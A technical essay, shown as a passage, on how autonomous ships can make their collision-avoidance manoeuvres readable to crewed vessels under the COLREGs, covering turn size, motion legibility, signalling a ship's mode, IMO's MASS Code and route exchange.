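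At night the watchkeeper can also look at the autonomous ship's lights. Before the turn, the crewed ship is 45° off the autonomous ship's starboard bow and sees its green sidelight. The light stays green after any turn of less than 45°, because the crewed ship is still on the starboard side. After a 30° turn, the watchkeeper would not see red until nine minutes later, when the ships were 3.1 miles apart. A 60° turn shows red at once to a ship within range, but sidelights need only be visible at 3 miles, so at 6 miles the watchkeeper may have to rely on the two white masthead lights. The apparent gap between these is proportional to the sine of the angle between the ship's heading and the line of sight, so a 5° turn narrows it by a tenth and a 30° turn by nearly two thirds.

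Cockcroft and Lameijer's guide to the collision rules, which Weber and colleagues quote, recommends a manoeuvre that uses the sidelights. The give-way ship turns far enough to bring the other vessel onto its opposite bow, then eases back, keeping the other vessel at the same angle off the bow until it is on its original course again. Suppose the autonomous ship turns 60°, which puts the crewed ship 15° off its port bow, and holds that angle. If β is the compass bearing of the crewed ship from the autonomous one, the range in miles is

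range = 1.5 / cos²((β − 15°)/2)

As β falls from 135° to 75°, the range falls from 6 miles to 2. The autonomous ship is back on its easterly course after 15 minutes, and the CPA is 2 × sin 60°, or 1.7 miles. The ship loses about 3½ minutes, little more than with the 30° turn, although its first turn is twice as large.

### Predictable and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed mathematical models of two properties that people had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. When a robot hand reaches for one of two objects that are close together, the straight path is the predictable one, but for most of its length it could lead to either object. Swinging away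 from the wrong object first is less predictable but makes the hand's target clear sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. Let C be the cost of a path as the observer would reckon it, for example its length. The most predictable path to a goal G is the one with the lowest C. An observer who has watched the robot move from S to Q can estimate its goal with Bayes' rule:

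P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here V_G(X) is the cost of the best path from X to G, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal beforehand. The fraction compares reaching G by way of the observed path with going there directly, so a goal loses probability if the path so far would be a detour. The legibility of a whole movement of duration T is the probability of the true goal G*, averaged over time with more weight on the early part:

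Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this online with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human arm. Some rated how well a path matched what they had expected, and others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and correctness, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would score 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reviews later studies that also found that legible motion conveys intent better.

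For a ship in a crossing, the "goal" is what it intends to do, either pass astern of the other vessel or carry on. The optimiser's small turn is right for someone who already knows the plan, but the watchkeeper on the crewed ship does not know it.

The same reasoning works with bearings in place of paths. Suppose the watchkeeper can measure a bearing with a standard error σ of 1° and starts by thinking it equally likely that the autonomous ship has turned and that it has not. If it has not, the bearing stays constant. If it has, the bearing changes by Δ. A watchkeeper who measures exactly that change should conclude

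P(turned) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ² / 2σ²))

Three minutes after a 5° turn, Δ is 0.43° and the probability is 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The probability rises to 60 per cent for a 10° turn, 87 per cent for 20° and 99 per cent for 30°. Averaging several bearings would improve the estimate, but rolling of the bridge wing would reduce its accuracy.

The delay matters more than the percentage. To be 95 per cent sure, the watchkeeper needs a change of about 2.4°, which a 30° turn produces in two and a half minutes and a 5° turn in ten. After ten minutes the ships are 3 miles apart, and the watchkeeper may already be turning the crewed ship, believing the other has done nothing.

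AIS shortens the wait, because a ship fitted with it normally broadcasts its heading as well as its position. The watchkeeper would then see the heading change from 090° to 095° within seconds. If the reported heading has an error of 1°, it is almost certain that the ship has turned. If the ship also yaws by about 3° either way in a swell, the probability drops to 80 per cent. But a heading of 095° does not show why the ship turned, since an autopilot may make a correction of that size for wind or current. A 30° turn in a crossing probably means that the ship is giving way. Weber and colleagues also cite sea trials in which AIS data was not always accurate, possibly because of delays, especially when the other vessels were manoeuvring. A skipper without an AIS receiver has only the ship's bearing and appearance to go on.

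A larger turn is not always clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa found that if a program plans a robot's path for legibility alone, the path can in some cases depart without limit from the one observers expect. In their second experiment, too much exaggeration made people more likely to believe that the robot was pursuing neither of its two possible goals. They therefore limit how far the path can depart from the expected one, so that observers still interpret it correctly. At sea, a ship that turned 120° to avoid a vessel 6 miles away would be conspicuous but baffling. Turns of 30° to 60° are noticeable, and they are familiar because officers learn to make them.

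### Numbers for "early" and "substantial"

Programmers need figures where the COLREGs have adjectives. One source is the Nautical Institute's guideline of passing at 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. In the crossing, the turn that achieves a passing distance D from a range R is

θ = 2 × arcsin(D/R)

From 6 miles, passing at 2 miles takes a turn of 39° and passing at 1 mile takes 19°. A 30° turn must begin at 7.7 miles to pass at 2 miles, or at 3.9 miles to pass at 1 mile, which is 27 or 14 minutes before the collision would occur. For a given passing distance, the earlier the ship turns, the less substantial the turn needs to be. A program that acts at 12 miles can achieve the 2-mile distance with a turn of 19°, so the designer has to set a minimum angle separately.

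Heistand and Payne (2025), in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, score a test run on ten measures. The score for the first course change is its size divided by 30°, up to a maximum of 1, so a 5° turn gets 0.17. They base the 30° figure on earlier research, which found that mariners often expect a turn of at least 30° and that case law puts the minimum at 35°. The score for the number of course changes falls from 0.99 for one to 0.54 for six and zero for ten. Another score falls as the ship spends more time switching between courses. Distance and time lost also count, but weakly. Over a 20-mile leg, an extra half mile lowers the distance score by about 0.02, while a 30° turn scores 0.83 higher than a 5° turn on the course-change measure. Software tuned to this scheme would make clear turns, but Heistand and Payne do not say what total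 score would make a ship safe.

A fixed turning angle is still a rough substitute for what the other crew can see. A designer could instead require the bearing to change by 2.4° within three minutes, the amount that made the watchkeeper 95 per cent sure. In the crossing, that means a turn of about 25° at 6 miles, close to the turn mariners usually make.

Porathe suggests using AIS records to find local values for what counts as early action. Navigators tend to keep other vessels out of a zone around their own ship, and this zone is larger in the open sea than in a narrow channel. A programmer could measure the zone for a particular area and treat action as early if it is taken while the other vessel is still outside it. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) lists several attempts to learn from such records, including a neural network trained on successful encounters.

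The records, however, contain nothing about the visibility, the radio conversations or the boats without AIS that led an officer to turn. Weber and colleagues add that a zone derived from passing distances shows how close ships came but not when they acted. They cite one analysis of timing, based on 13 days of traffic in Norwegian waters. Ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach and passed at about 0.6 miles, with a wide spread. In the crossing, those averages would mean a turn of only about 14°, which leaves the watchkeeper about 75 per cent sure after three minutes. The comparison is loose because the averages mix many speeds and angles of approach, but it suggests that software trained on ordinary traffic could learn turns that are hard to see.

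Time limits are another way to make "early" checkable. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) writes the rules in a formal logic. Once an encounter has persisted for a set time, the give-way ship must make a detectable manoeuvre within a further period, and the collision risk must be gone within twice that period. A computer can then search for situations in which the software breaks the rule. Someone still has to choose the length of the period, whereas fuzzy logic avoids a single cut-off by working with degrees. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a fuzzy logic system that turns distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust". Weber and colleagues report the criticism that such systems are hard to verify.

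These figures don't prevent a ship from turning five times when one turn would do, so planners also penalise changes to the plan. *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (2019) adds transition terms for speed and course to the planner's cost function, alongside the terms for following the route and avoiding obstacles. In *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019) modified their short-term planner to reduce oscillation in turns. They also gave the layer above it a state machine, which assigns each nearby vessel a role under the rules and changes that role only when set conditions hold. This makes a noisy measurement less likely to switch the ship back and forth between giving way and standing on.

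### The same crossing under different settings

Weber and colleagues showed what can happen without such restraints. They used AIM, a program by the marine technology company Wärtsilä that normally proposes a manoeuvre for an officer to accept, and set it to accept its own proposals. AIM surrounds the ship with a safety domain, an off-centre oval that other vessels should not enter, and acts when the TCPA falls below a threshold. In an encounter between three ships near the Danish island of Anholt, the researchers first changed only that threshold, to 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes. This changed the kind of manoeuvre AIM proposed, not just its size.

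They then simulated a container ship at 20 knots giving way to a chemical tanker at 14.5 knots. With the recommended safety domain, which extends 0.37 miles ahead, the container ship turned at a range of 4.8 miles. With a 1-mile domain, it turned at 5.4 miles. The researchers judged that such turns may not be distinct enough, because the ship did not point astern of the tanker as an officer would expect. When they doubled the size of the tanker's domain, the tanker also turned, although it should have held its course.

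In another run, the container ship was on course to pass half a mile ahead of the tanker. AIM alternated between classing the tanker as dangerous and not dangerous, and eventually turned the container ship to starboard. This put the container ship on a path through the tanker's domain, so the tanker also turned to starboard. That left room ahead, and the container ship turned back to port. Each turn followed from the settings, but an officer watching from a third ship could not have predicted the next one.

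The second program, SHIPMAN, works more simply. It steers towards a point astern of the other ship, five ship lengths away in these trials. In the crossing this would mean a turn of about 51°, enough to show the red sidelight and clearer than the first program's turn. But SHIPMAN started to act only at 30 ship lengths, whereas the first program turned in reasonable time. For a 169-metre ship, 30 lengths is 2.7 miles, with less than ten minutes to go, and a watchkeeper on the other ship might well have acted alone before then.

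Weber and colleagues attribute some of AIM's erratic tracks to algorithms having "no memory". Each manoeuvre produces a new route, and the next calculation starts from that route without considering the encounter that caused it. In one crossing, the stand-on ship's planned route included a turn to port. AIM made a port turn although its own display marked the manoeuvre as contrary to the COLREGs. The give-way ship slowed down, the stand-on ship recalculated and turned again, and this triggered another manoeuvre by the give-way ship. The ships passed safely.

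The researchers also ran three encounters, each with three ships, that human navigators had already handled in a simulator. The navigators' tracks were orderly, even though people interpret the rules differently. The programs' tracks were similar under some settings and erratic under others. Weber and colleagues compared the tracks by eye, AIM was still under development and not intended for automatic use, and there was no wind or current. The trials therefore show little about how often a finished system would behave this way, but they do show that a watchkeeper could not predict a ship's turn just from knowing which software it used, since the settings changed the manoeuvre.

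### Imitating human navigators

In *Programming “The ordinary practice of seamen” into the AI-navigator* (2022), Porathe returned to the proposal that software should manoeuvre as a human navigator would. Porathe accepted that the clarity this brings may conflict with taking the shortest route and saving fuel, but put clarity first for as long as ships with and without crews share the sea.

Researchers have since begun to train software on navigators' behaviour. *Learning human collision avoidance behavior for autonomous ships* (2026) used recordings from a bridge simulator to train separate models for crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. In three simulated cases, the models avoided collision with smooth manoeuvres, and their rudder commands closely resembled those of the human navigators. The study did not test whether watchkeepers on other ships would find the manoeuvres easy to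 understand.

Imitating human navigators makes a ship predictable, in Dragan and Srinivasa's terms, but makes it legible only if those navigators make bold, early turns. If their turns are nearer the 14° that the Norwegian averages suggest, the ship's turns will be equally hard to read. It would be better to train the software only on human manoeuvres that other officers understood at once, but AIS does not record which those were. Porathe would like the software to keep learning throughout its service, but doubts that IMO would accept a system whose behaviour it could not certify in advance. Other crews would also benefit from fixed behaviour, because what they learned about a ship last year would still hold.

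### The cost of a clear turn

Readable turns lengthen voyages, and shipowners may object to this. In the crossing, the 30° turn adds about 2¼ minutes by the closest approach, against 5 seconds for the 5° turn. Ten such encounters in a day would add about 22 minutes, or 1.6 per cent. The fuel cost is significant on a busy route, but the 5° turn avoids it by passing a quarter of a mile from another ship whose crew cannot tell that the vessel has turned. The 30° turn adds little more than a minute compared with a 20° turn, which already passes at a mile. *Good seamanship trajectory planner for autonomous ships* (Autonomous Ship Conference, 2025) describes a method that explicitly ranks safety above efficiency, though it also generates new paths whenever another vessel moves unexpectedly, which could bring back the repeated turns.

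Dense traffic raises a harder objection. By the closest approach, the 30° turn has taken the autonomous ship 1.7 miles south of its track, so it would cut across the path of a third ship keeping pace on a parallel course a mile and a half to starboard. Porathe uses the crowded waters off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, to show how giving way to one ship can create a conflict with the next, and then with others, with unpredictable results. The third ship's crew may also misread a turn that was clear to the crew it was meant for. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) studies planning for several observers at once, some of whom can see only part of the movement, and its planning has to trade clarity against efficiency.

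Rule 8 allows for this by making a large turn conditional on sea room. The ship can slow down instead. If the autonomous ship dropped from 12 knots to 6 at a range of 6 miles, the CPA would be 1.9 miles, more than the 30° turn achieves. The bearing would change by 2.3° in three minutes, enough to make the watchkeeper 93 per cent sure. In practice, a loaded ship takes many minutes to lose that much speed, and its lights and outline look the same as it slows. Heistand and Payne think observers would hardly notice a change of less than 5 knots by looking at the bow wave and wake.

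Planners for crowded waters are improving, but mostly at avoiding collisions. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) extends the pairwise steering rules to any number of vessels. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) has each vessel plan for its neighbours as well as itself. In simulations of Amsterdam's canals with two and four vessels, every vessel reached its goal without a collision. The method assumes that the other vessels will keep their present course and speed, and it is weakest at junctions where several vessels manoeuvre at once. *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic* (Mahipala, Tran and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and uses a probabilistic model to infer what other ships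 intend, just as watchkeepers must infer what an autonomous ship intends. Early, steady manoeuvres by crewed ships should make the model's inference easier too.

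## Whether to mark a ship as navigating itself, and what the rules allow

A clear turn shows a watchkeeper what another ship is doing, but not whether an officer, an operator ashore or a computer program ordered it. In *Interaction Between Manned and Autonomous Ships*, Porathe considers whether an autonomous ship should signal that it is in "self-drive" mode or go unmarked like any other ship that obeys the COLREGs, and favours the signal. Most of the seafarers in the surveys also wanted to know a ship's mode, the first of the five items a watchkeeper needs, but this doesn't prove that a mark would make encounters safer.

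### What the mark could be

Porathe's purple light would be a lamp at the masthead, visible from every direction after dark. Ships use purple for nothing else, and the car industry has debated the same colour for self-driving cars. A ship has to broadcast its mode for the letter "A" to appear beside its symbol on other ships' charts or radar screens. AIS position reports already include a status field, with values such as "at anchor" and "engaged in fishing", and a new value could mean "navigating autonomously". MarineLink's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) calls for such a designation, along with special lights, day shapes and sound signals.

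These marks would reach the watchkeeper at very different times. Annex I of the COLREGs sets the minimum intensity of a ship's light, in candela, as

I = 3.43 × 10⁶ × T × D² × K^(−D)

where D is the required range in miles, T is the faintest illumination the eye can pick out (2 × 10⁻⁷ lux), and K is the fraction of light that survives each mile of air (0.8 in fairly clear weather). A range of 3 miles takes 12 candela and a range of 6 miles takes 94. A purple lamp would need nearly eight times the intensity of an ordinary all-round light to be visible as early as the masthead lights. Its designer would also have to check that it doesn't look red at the limit of its range, because purple is a mixture of red and blue, and all-round red lights already have meanings.

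The lamp is no use by day. The standard black ball is 0.6 metres across, and the unaided eye resolves about one minute of arc, so an officer without binoculars could make out the ball at about 1.1 nautical miles.

| Mark | Who could receive it | Time left in the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Purple light with a 6-mile range | Anyone looking, at night | 21 minutes |
| Purple light with a 3-mile range | Anyone looking, at night | 11 minutes |
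| Day shape of 0.6 metres | Anyone looking, by day | 4 minutes, or more with binoculars |
| Distinctive whistle signal | Anyone within a mile or two, including in fog | 4 to 7 minutes |
| AIS status shown as "A" | Ships with AIS and a display that shows the status | The full half hour |

Only the broadcast reaches a merchant ship's watchkeeper early enough to affect how they plan for the encounter. The light and the whistle would mainly serve people in small boats, and there is some evidence that these people want them. In *Automation transparency in the maritime domain*, an NTNU thesis, users tried external displays for passengers and leisure boaters in a virtual-reality simulator. The thesis concludes that the displays should include the vessel's status and intention, because people need more information from an autonomous vessel than from a conventional one. It describes the results as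 promising but says physical experiments are needed to confirm them.

### What other crews would gain

One benefit of a mark is that crews could learn the habits of autonomous ships. A pilot who meets them every week could find out at what distance they usually turn, but would need the mark to know which ships were under software control at the time.

Officers can learn what to expect from marked ships only if ships with the same mark behave alike. The two programs Weber and colleagues tested began to give way at very different distances, so an officer used to the one that gives way earlier would conclude that a ship running the other had failed to act. The mark would have to include the software's make and version, which a broadcast could carry but a lamp could not, or regulators would have to set a common minimum distance for all makes.

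A mark would also let the watchkeeper call the VTS at once and prepare to manoeuvre instead of waiting for a reply, since most current software cannot interpret VHF calls or whistle signals. A watchkeeper who doesn't know that software is steering may call the ship, wait, call again and sound five blasts while the two crossing ships get more than a quarter of a mile closer every minute.

This argument is weaker for ships built to IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The Code provides that every such ship has a human master, on board or ashore, with the means to intervene. If people run the ship from a remote operations centre, their control station should be able to communicate through the ship's own equipment. Somebody should therefore answer the VHF call, perhaps after a delay, and a caller who saw the mark would know to allow for one.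 If the link to shore has failed, though, silence would indicate a more serious problem.

The mark would also let other crews know that the ship's look-out may be a camera. Rules 11 to 18, which include the give-way and stand-on duties, apply only to vessels in sight of one another. MarineLink reports that American courts treat a vessel as "in sight" only if it is observed by the human eye, not by radar, and that it is unsettled whether an infrared camera counts. A watchkeeper in patchy fog who knew that the other ship relied on cameras would have reason to prepare to follow Rule 19 as well.

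### Objections to a mark

The most basic objection to marking is that the collision rules treat ships alike, whoever steers them. According to MarineLink, the COLREGs' definition of a vessel, which covers "every description of watercraft" usable for transport, is broad enough to include autonomous ships. Many special lights in the rules do change who gives way. For example, most other ships must keep out of the way of one showing red, white and red in a vertical line, because it has little ability to manoeuvre. A watchkeeper might think a purple light has a similar meaning and give way to a ship that should give way to them. Conceição and colleagues found a tendency to keep farther from unmanned ships, which is consistent with this concern.

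The flashing yellow light on a hovercraft is a precedent for a light that doesn't alter these duties. Under Rule 23, a hovercraft shows the light while it rides on its air cushion and turns it off when it settles on the water. The light warns others that the craft may be drifting well off its heading, but Rule 15 still applies in a crossing with another power-driven vessel. It is in effect a mode light, and officers already learn it alongside the others. A purple light could work the same way if colleges taught that it left the steering rules unchanged.

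Another objection is that people might exploit a ship known to yield. If the roles in the crossing were reversed and the crewed ship had to give way, Rule 17 would eventually oblige the autonomous ship to act, and a well-built program would always do so. A watchkeeper who knew this might hold course and leave the turn to the software. Drivers can similarly cut in on a car that is sure to brake, but doing this at sea is more dangerous because a cargo ship turns slowly and the software may wait until little room is left.

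The trick would also leave evidence, because under IMO's Code ships should carry a voyage data recorder and store logged data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. The tendency in simulators to keep farther from unmanned ships also suggests that crews wouldn't exploit them, though a simulator removes the commercial pressure to save time. Researchers could get better evidence without autonomous ships by studying the ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør, which Porathe reports habitually keep out of the way in most situations. If seafarers exploit predictable courtesy, AIS records from the strait should show that ships give way to these ferries less often than to comparable vessels.

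The mark can also be wrong after a change of mode, which is most likely when the traffic becomes difficult and a person takes over. Let h be the share of encounters in which a person has taken over, and e the chance that the mark stays on afterwards. If the mark is always on while the software navigates, then

P(person steering, given the mark) = h × e / (1 − h + h × e)

Suppose the mark is left on in one of every five cases where a person takes over the steering. If people take over in a tenth of encounters, about 2 per cent of ships showing the mark have a person steering. If they take over in half, as they might in a crowded strait, the figure is about 17 per cent. The mark would be least reliable in crowded waters, where other crews most need it.

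Most of this error would come from people forgetting to change the mark. On today's ships an officer sets the AIS status field by hand, and an operator who has just taken over in an emergency has more urgent things to do. The ship could instead set the mark from the same signal that transfers control. Ships under the Code should already have that signal, since only one place should have control at a time, and the ship and the remote centre should both clearly show which one has it. An automatic mark would still leave borderline cases, such as when an operator approves each turn the software proposes.

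Some ships that count as autonomous should not carry the mark. IMO's definition of a MASS is broad, and the Code covers individual functions even when a crew handles the rest. A ship could qualify because people ashore run its machinery, while officers navigate from the bridge as usual. If every MASS showed a purple light, watchkeepers on other ships could not reliably tell from it who was steering. The mark should therefore depend only on navigation, as Porathe's definition of "autonomous mode" does.

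Another drawback of a mark is that thieves and pirates could see it too. Porathe's light would indicate only that software was navigating, and a full crew might be aboard, but people may well take it to mean that nobody is. Under the Code, ships should have means to detect intruders and physical attacks, which would matter more on a marked ship.

### How a new light enters the collision rules

Rule 20 bars ships from showing extra lights at night, with an exception for lights that "cannot be mistaken for the lights specified in these Rules". An owner could argue that this exception already makes a purple lamp lawful. But officers on other ships would not be obliged to know what the lamp meant, so few would understand it until the rules prescribed it.

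Rule 1 lets governments prescribe some signals themselves. Knowledge of Sea's *Rule of the Road (COLREG)* and Rubicon 3's *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (IRPCS)* reproduce its text. An authority may make special rules for harbours, roadsteads, rivers, lakes and inland waterways, as long as they conform as closely as possible to the COLREGs. A country could use this power to require a mark on an autonomous harbour ferry. Governments may also prescribe extra lights for warships, convoys and fishing fleets, but this does not cover a merchant ship sailing alone.

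The same rule excuses a vessel "of any special construction or purpose" that cannot comply with the requirements for lights. MarineLink describes this exemption as strictly limited, and an autonomous cargo ship would struggle to qualify because it can carry ordinary lights. A new signal for the open sea therefore requires an amendment to the rules.

To amend the COLREGs, two thirds of those voting in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee must support the change, and then two thirds in its Assembly, which meets every other year. The amendment takes effect on a date the Assembly sets, unless more than a third of the countries in the convention object beforehand. An amendment that the Assembly adopted in 2001 added a flashing red light for wing-in-ground craft, which fly just above the water, and came into force in 2003.

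The procedure can thus be fairly quick once governments agree, but they may not agree even on a signal that ships have already tried. Singapore asks ships that cross the traffic lanes of its strait at night to show three green lights in a vertical line. With Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two other major flag states, it proposed that the COLREGs should require this signal from every ship of 50 metres or more that crosses an IMO-adopted traffic separation scheme. The proposal seems to date from 2016, because an undated trade report of it, republished by the British company Poseidon Navigation, mentions a collision off Singapore that August between a very large crude carrier and a 14,000-container ship, which fits the *Dream II* and the *MSC Alexandra*. The COLREGs still contain no such signal.

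The green lights would have addressed the mistake that the *Artardi*'s pilot made. They show that a ship is about to cross the lanes, and if every crossing ferry showed them at night, a pilot who saw a ferry without them would have reason to doubt that it was about to cross. Knowing a ship's plan is more useful to a watchkeeper predicting its movements than knowing what kind of ship it is.

The proposal also shows how few colours are left. Ships clearing mines already display three green all-round lights, and other vessels should not come within 1,000 metres of them. Those lights form a triangle and Singapore's form a line, but a distant officer would see a green glow before making out the pattern. Purple avoids that confusion, but officers have not yet learned what it means.

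### IMO's review and its decision on the COLREGs

In 2021, IMO finished a regulatory scoping exercise that compared its treaties with the four degrees of autonomy. In its briefing on the results, IMO reported that the committee preferred a single goal-based instrument, which would set out what a ship must achieve and leave the choice of equipment largely open. This instrument might be a "MASS Code" covering all four degrees.

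According to MarineLink, the exercise concluded that IMO should develop interpretations of the existing collision rules (COLREGs), or equivalents to them, for ships with seafarers on board, and amend the rules for autonomous ships without seafarers. In both cases the COLREGs should remain the reference point and keep as much of their present content as possible. The exercise did not settle which lights, shapes or sound signals should change. MarineLink also doubts that the COLREGs permit "equivalences". If they don't, amendment would be the only secure method even for ships with crews.

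Two years later, in June 2023, the committee agreed that the COLREGs did not need amending for the time being to accommodate the MASS Code, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Moves Ahead With Voluntary Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2023). Autonomous ships would follow the usual rules on avoiding collisions and keeping a look-out.

This decision makes sense because keeping the rules the same also keeps a watchkeeper's duties towards every power-driven ship the same. But a mark could be added without changing those duties, as the hovercraft light shows, and the reported decision does not mention marks. In practice, the decision ruled out a new light for now, because a new light would need an amendment and none was being prepared for autonomous ships.

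### What the MASS Code requires a ship to show

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July. Governments may choose whether to apply it. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. It excludes warships, government ships in non-commercial service and high-speed cargo craft. Because it covers only cargo ships, it doesn't apply to self-driving passenger ferries, although these would meet kayaks and leisure boats every day.

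One of its objectives, in paragraph 1.3, is to let all ships coexist safely "without impeding or negatively impacting each other". Under paragraph 8.1.1, an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships. A mark that leaves the right of way unchanged would be compatible with these provisions, but neither requires one. Several later paragraphs deal with transparency, and most name the people who should receive the information.

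| Paragraph | What the ship or its software should make known | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4.5 | That the ship is entering or operating in a fallback state | Onboard crew and remote operators |
| 9.13 | System operations and decision-making, through transparent design | Nobody named |
| 10.4 | The technology, how developers built it and how it operates | "Relevant personnel" |
| 10.7 | Context, task status and feedback on commands | Onboard crew and remote operators |
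| 16.4.2 | The information the navigation system has obtained and its analysis | Nobody named; "accessible as necessary" |
| 18.2.5 | Where control of the ship currently lies | The remote operations centre and people on board |

Of these, 16.4.2 comes closest to addressing transparency for other ships. Under it, the navigation system should continuously analyse the situation, predict how it will develop, and have a way to make all that analysis accessible "as necessary". This would include which vessels the software has detected and what it expects them to do. A government that wanted ships to share this with other crews could read "as necessary" to include them. However, a manufacturer could also comply by giving the operator ashore a good display, and that is the more natural reading because the chapter is about the ship's own navigation.

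The provisions on collisions don't fill the gap. Paragraph 16.2 applies the COLREGs in full, including Rule 8's requirement for a manoeuvre that others can readily notice. Paragraph 16.4.3 calls for decisions that are "timely" and within safe operating limits, and for actions that do not create an intolerable risk to other ships, but not for the ship to announce them.

Nothing in the Code or its annexes requires a ship to show its mode or intentions to other ships. The Code mentions other ships as recipients of information only in connection with security. Under paragraph 12.6, a ship's systems should provide enough information during and after a security event to protect outside responders, other ships and the sea. The Code also says remote operators should be able to exchange timely information with "third parties", such as traffic services, ports, pilots, maintenance workers and people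 in distress. The list is open-ended, so an officer calling from another ship might count, but this only gives operators the means to answer that officer.

The Code generates much of the information a watchkeeper would want. Each ship should carry a record of which functions are autonomous in each phase of a voyage, who supervises them and from where, and the limits within which the ship can operate safely. Annex 2 suggests that these limits might include wave heights, visibility or a maximum number of ships within six miles. Some of the seafarers surveyed by Miyoshi and colleagues and by NTNU's researchers asked about these matters. But the Code specifies only that owners should communicate operational conditions to "relevant parties". If flag states published the limits in a register, a watchkeeper or VTS officer could look up a ship by the identity it already broadcasts, without a new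 light or an amendment.

The Code's most troubling omission concerns fallback states, which a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its stated capabilities and limits. The ship might then stop or hold its position in a busy lane. Its operators should receive an alert, but the Code does not call for alerting nearby vessels. The COLREGs already provide a signal that could sometimes be used for this. Two red lights or two black balls in a vertical line mean that exceptional circumstances prevent a ship from manoeuvring as the rules require, and that other ships must keep clear. A ship with no crew would need to display the signal automatically or from ashore. Lawyers could dispute whether a software fault counts as an exceptional circumstance, and the signal would be misleading on a ship that could still steer.

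### The timetable to a mandatory code

In May 2026 The Maritime Executive expected the Code to become mandatory as early as 2028, but IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) schedules only the development of a mandatory version for that year, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, several delegations thought even 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption. IMO's road map includes a later check on whether the mandatory text is mature enough, after which the date of entry into force may change.

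Before then, in an "experience-building phase", governments report how the voluntary Code works. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding human-automation interaction to the Code, and the committee decided to consider the proposal during this phase, along with the evidence. Some of the evidence will come from ships now on trial. IMO records that Japan reported on the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project, which uses four vessels and two remote operations centres, and that Russia submitted results from autonomous ships under its own flag.

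The working group ran out of time in May to design the phase or to write specific requests to IMO's other bodies. That work passes to the committee's next session, in mid-December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, 2026). The group's draft tasks are to develop a framework for the phase, a reporting template with its data fields, specifications for a data repository and the requests to other bodies. The amendments up for adoption at the session concern the SOLAS convention on safety at sea, two codes for gas-carrying and gas-fuelled ships, and rules on access for inspections, but not the COLREGs.

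The reporting template will affect what governments learn about marking. If it records only failures on board, by 2030 they will know a good deal about sensors and links to shore but little about the crews of other ships. If it also records whether the ship broadcast its mode, how far off it gave way, and whether other vessels called it or manoeuvred unexpectedly, governments could compare marked and unmarked ships. For that comparison, some ships would have to carry a mark during the phase, and a value in the AIS status field is the simplest candidate because it needs no change to the collision rules.

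A purple light would take longer because it would require amending the COLREGs. The mandatory Code will enter into force through a new chapter of SOLAS, which does not amend them. The Assembly is due to meet in late 2027, in 2029 and in late 2031, the last only weeks before the Code's planned entry into force. For the light to be in force by then, if it needed the same two years as the one for wing-in-ground craft, the Assembly would have to adopt it by 2029, before the mandatory Code is due for adoption.

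## Sending the planned route to other ships

Before a ship leaves port, its officers must plan the voyage from berth to berth. The plan is a list of waypoints, the positions at which the ship will change course, and it normally stays in the ship's own electronic chart display (ECDIS). In route exchange, the ship sends the next few waypoints to other ships and to shore. A watchkeeper who receives them can see turns that the other ship has planned but not yet made.

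European research projects developed the technique for crewed ships. *Service Description* (Billesø, 2015), a Danish Maritime Authority report, explains the motive by citing Liu and Wu's study of 100 collision reports from six countries. The study found that communication problems were among the most prominent causes, and that navigators' reluctance to exchange information lay behind these problems. When the ECDIS sends a route automatically, the exchange doesn't depend on an officer deciding to use the radio.

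### From one chart to another

Billesø describes the version that ACCSEAS, a project of North Sea maritime authorities, built on a prototype chart display. The ship transmits only the route an officer has activated. The message includes at least one waypoint behind the ship and one ahead, and the crew can set how many more to include by number, distance or time. The ship repeats the message every six minutes by default. It also sends the message whenever someone changes the route, the ship moves on to its next waypoint, or the expected arrival at the next waypoint shifts by more than a set amount, such as ten minutes.

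The receiving display hides all these routes at first, to keep the chart readable. When the watchkeeper selects a ship, its route appears as a green line, with a dotted segment joining the ship's present position to its next waypoint. The line fades as the message ages and eventually disappears if no new message arrives. If the watchkeeper points at a spot on the line, the display draws a second line from there to where their own ship will be when the other ship is due at that spot, and gives the distance.

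A later European project, Sea Traffic Management (STM), sent the next seven waypoints and marked a predicted meeting point, or "rendezvous", on the chart. Let p(s) be the position s miles along a ship's route and V its speed. The distance between the two ships after a time t is then

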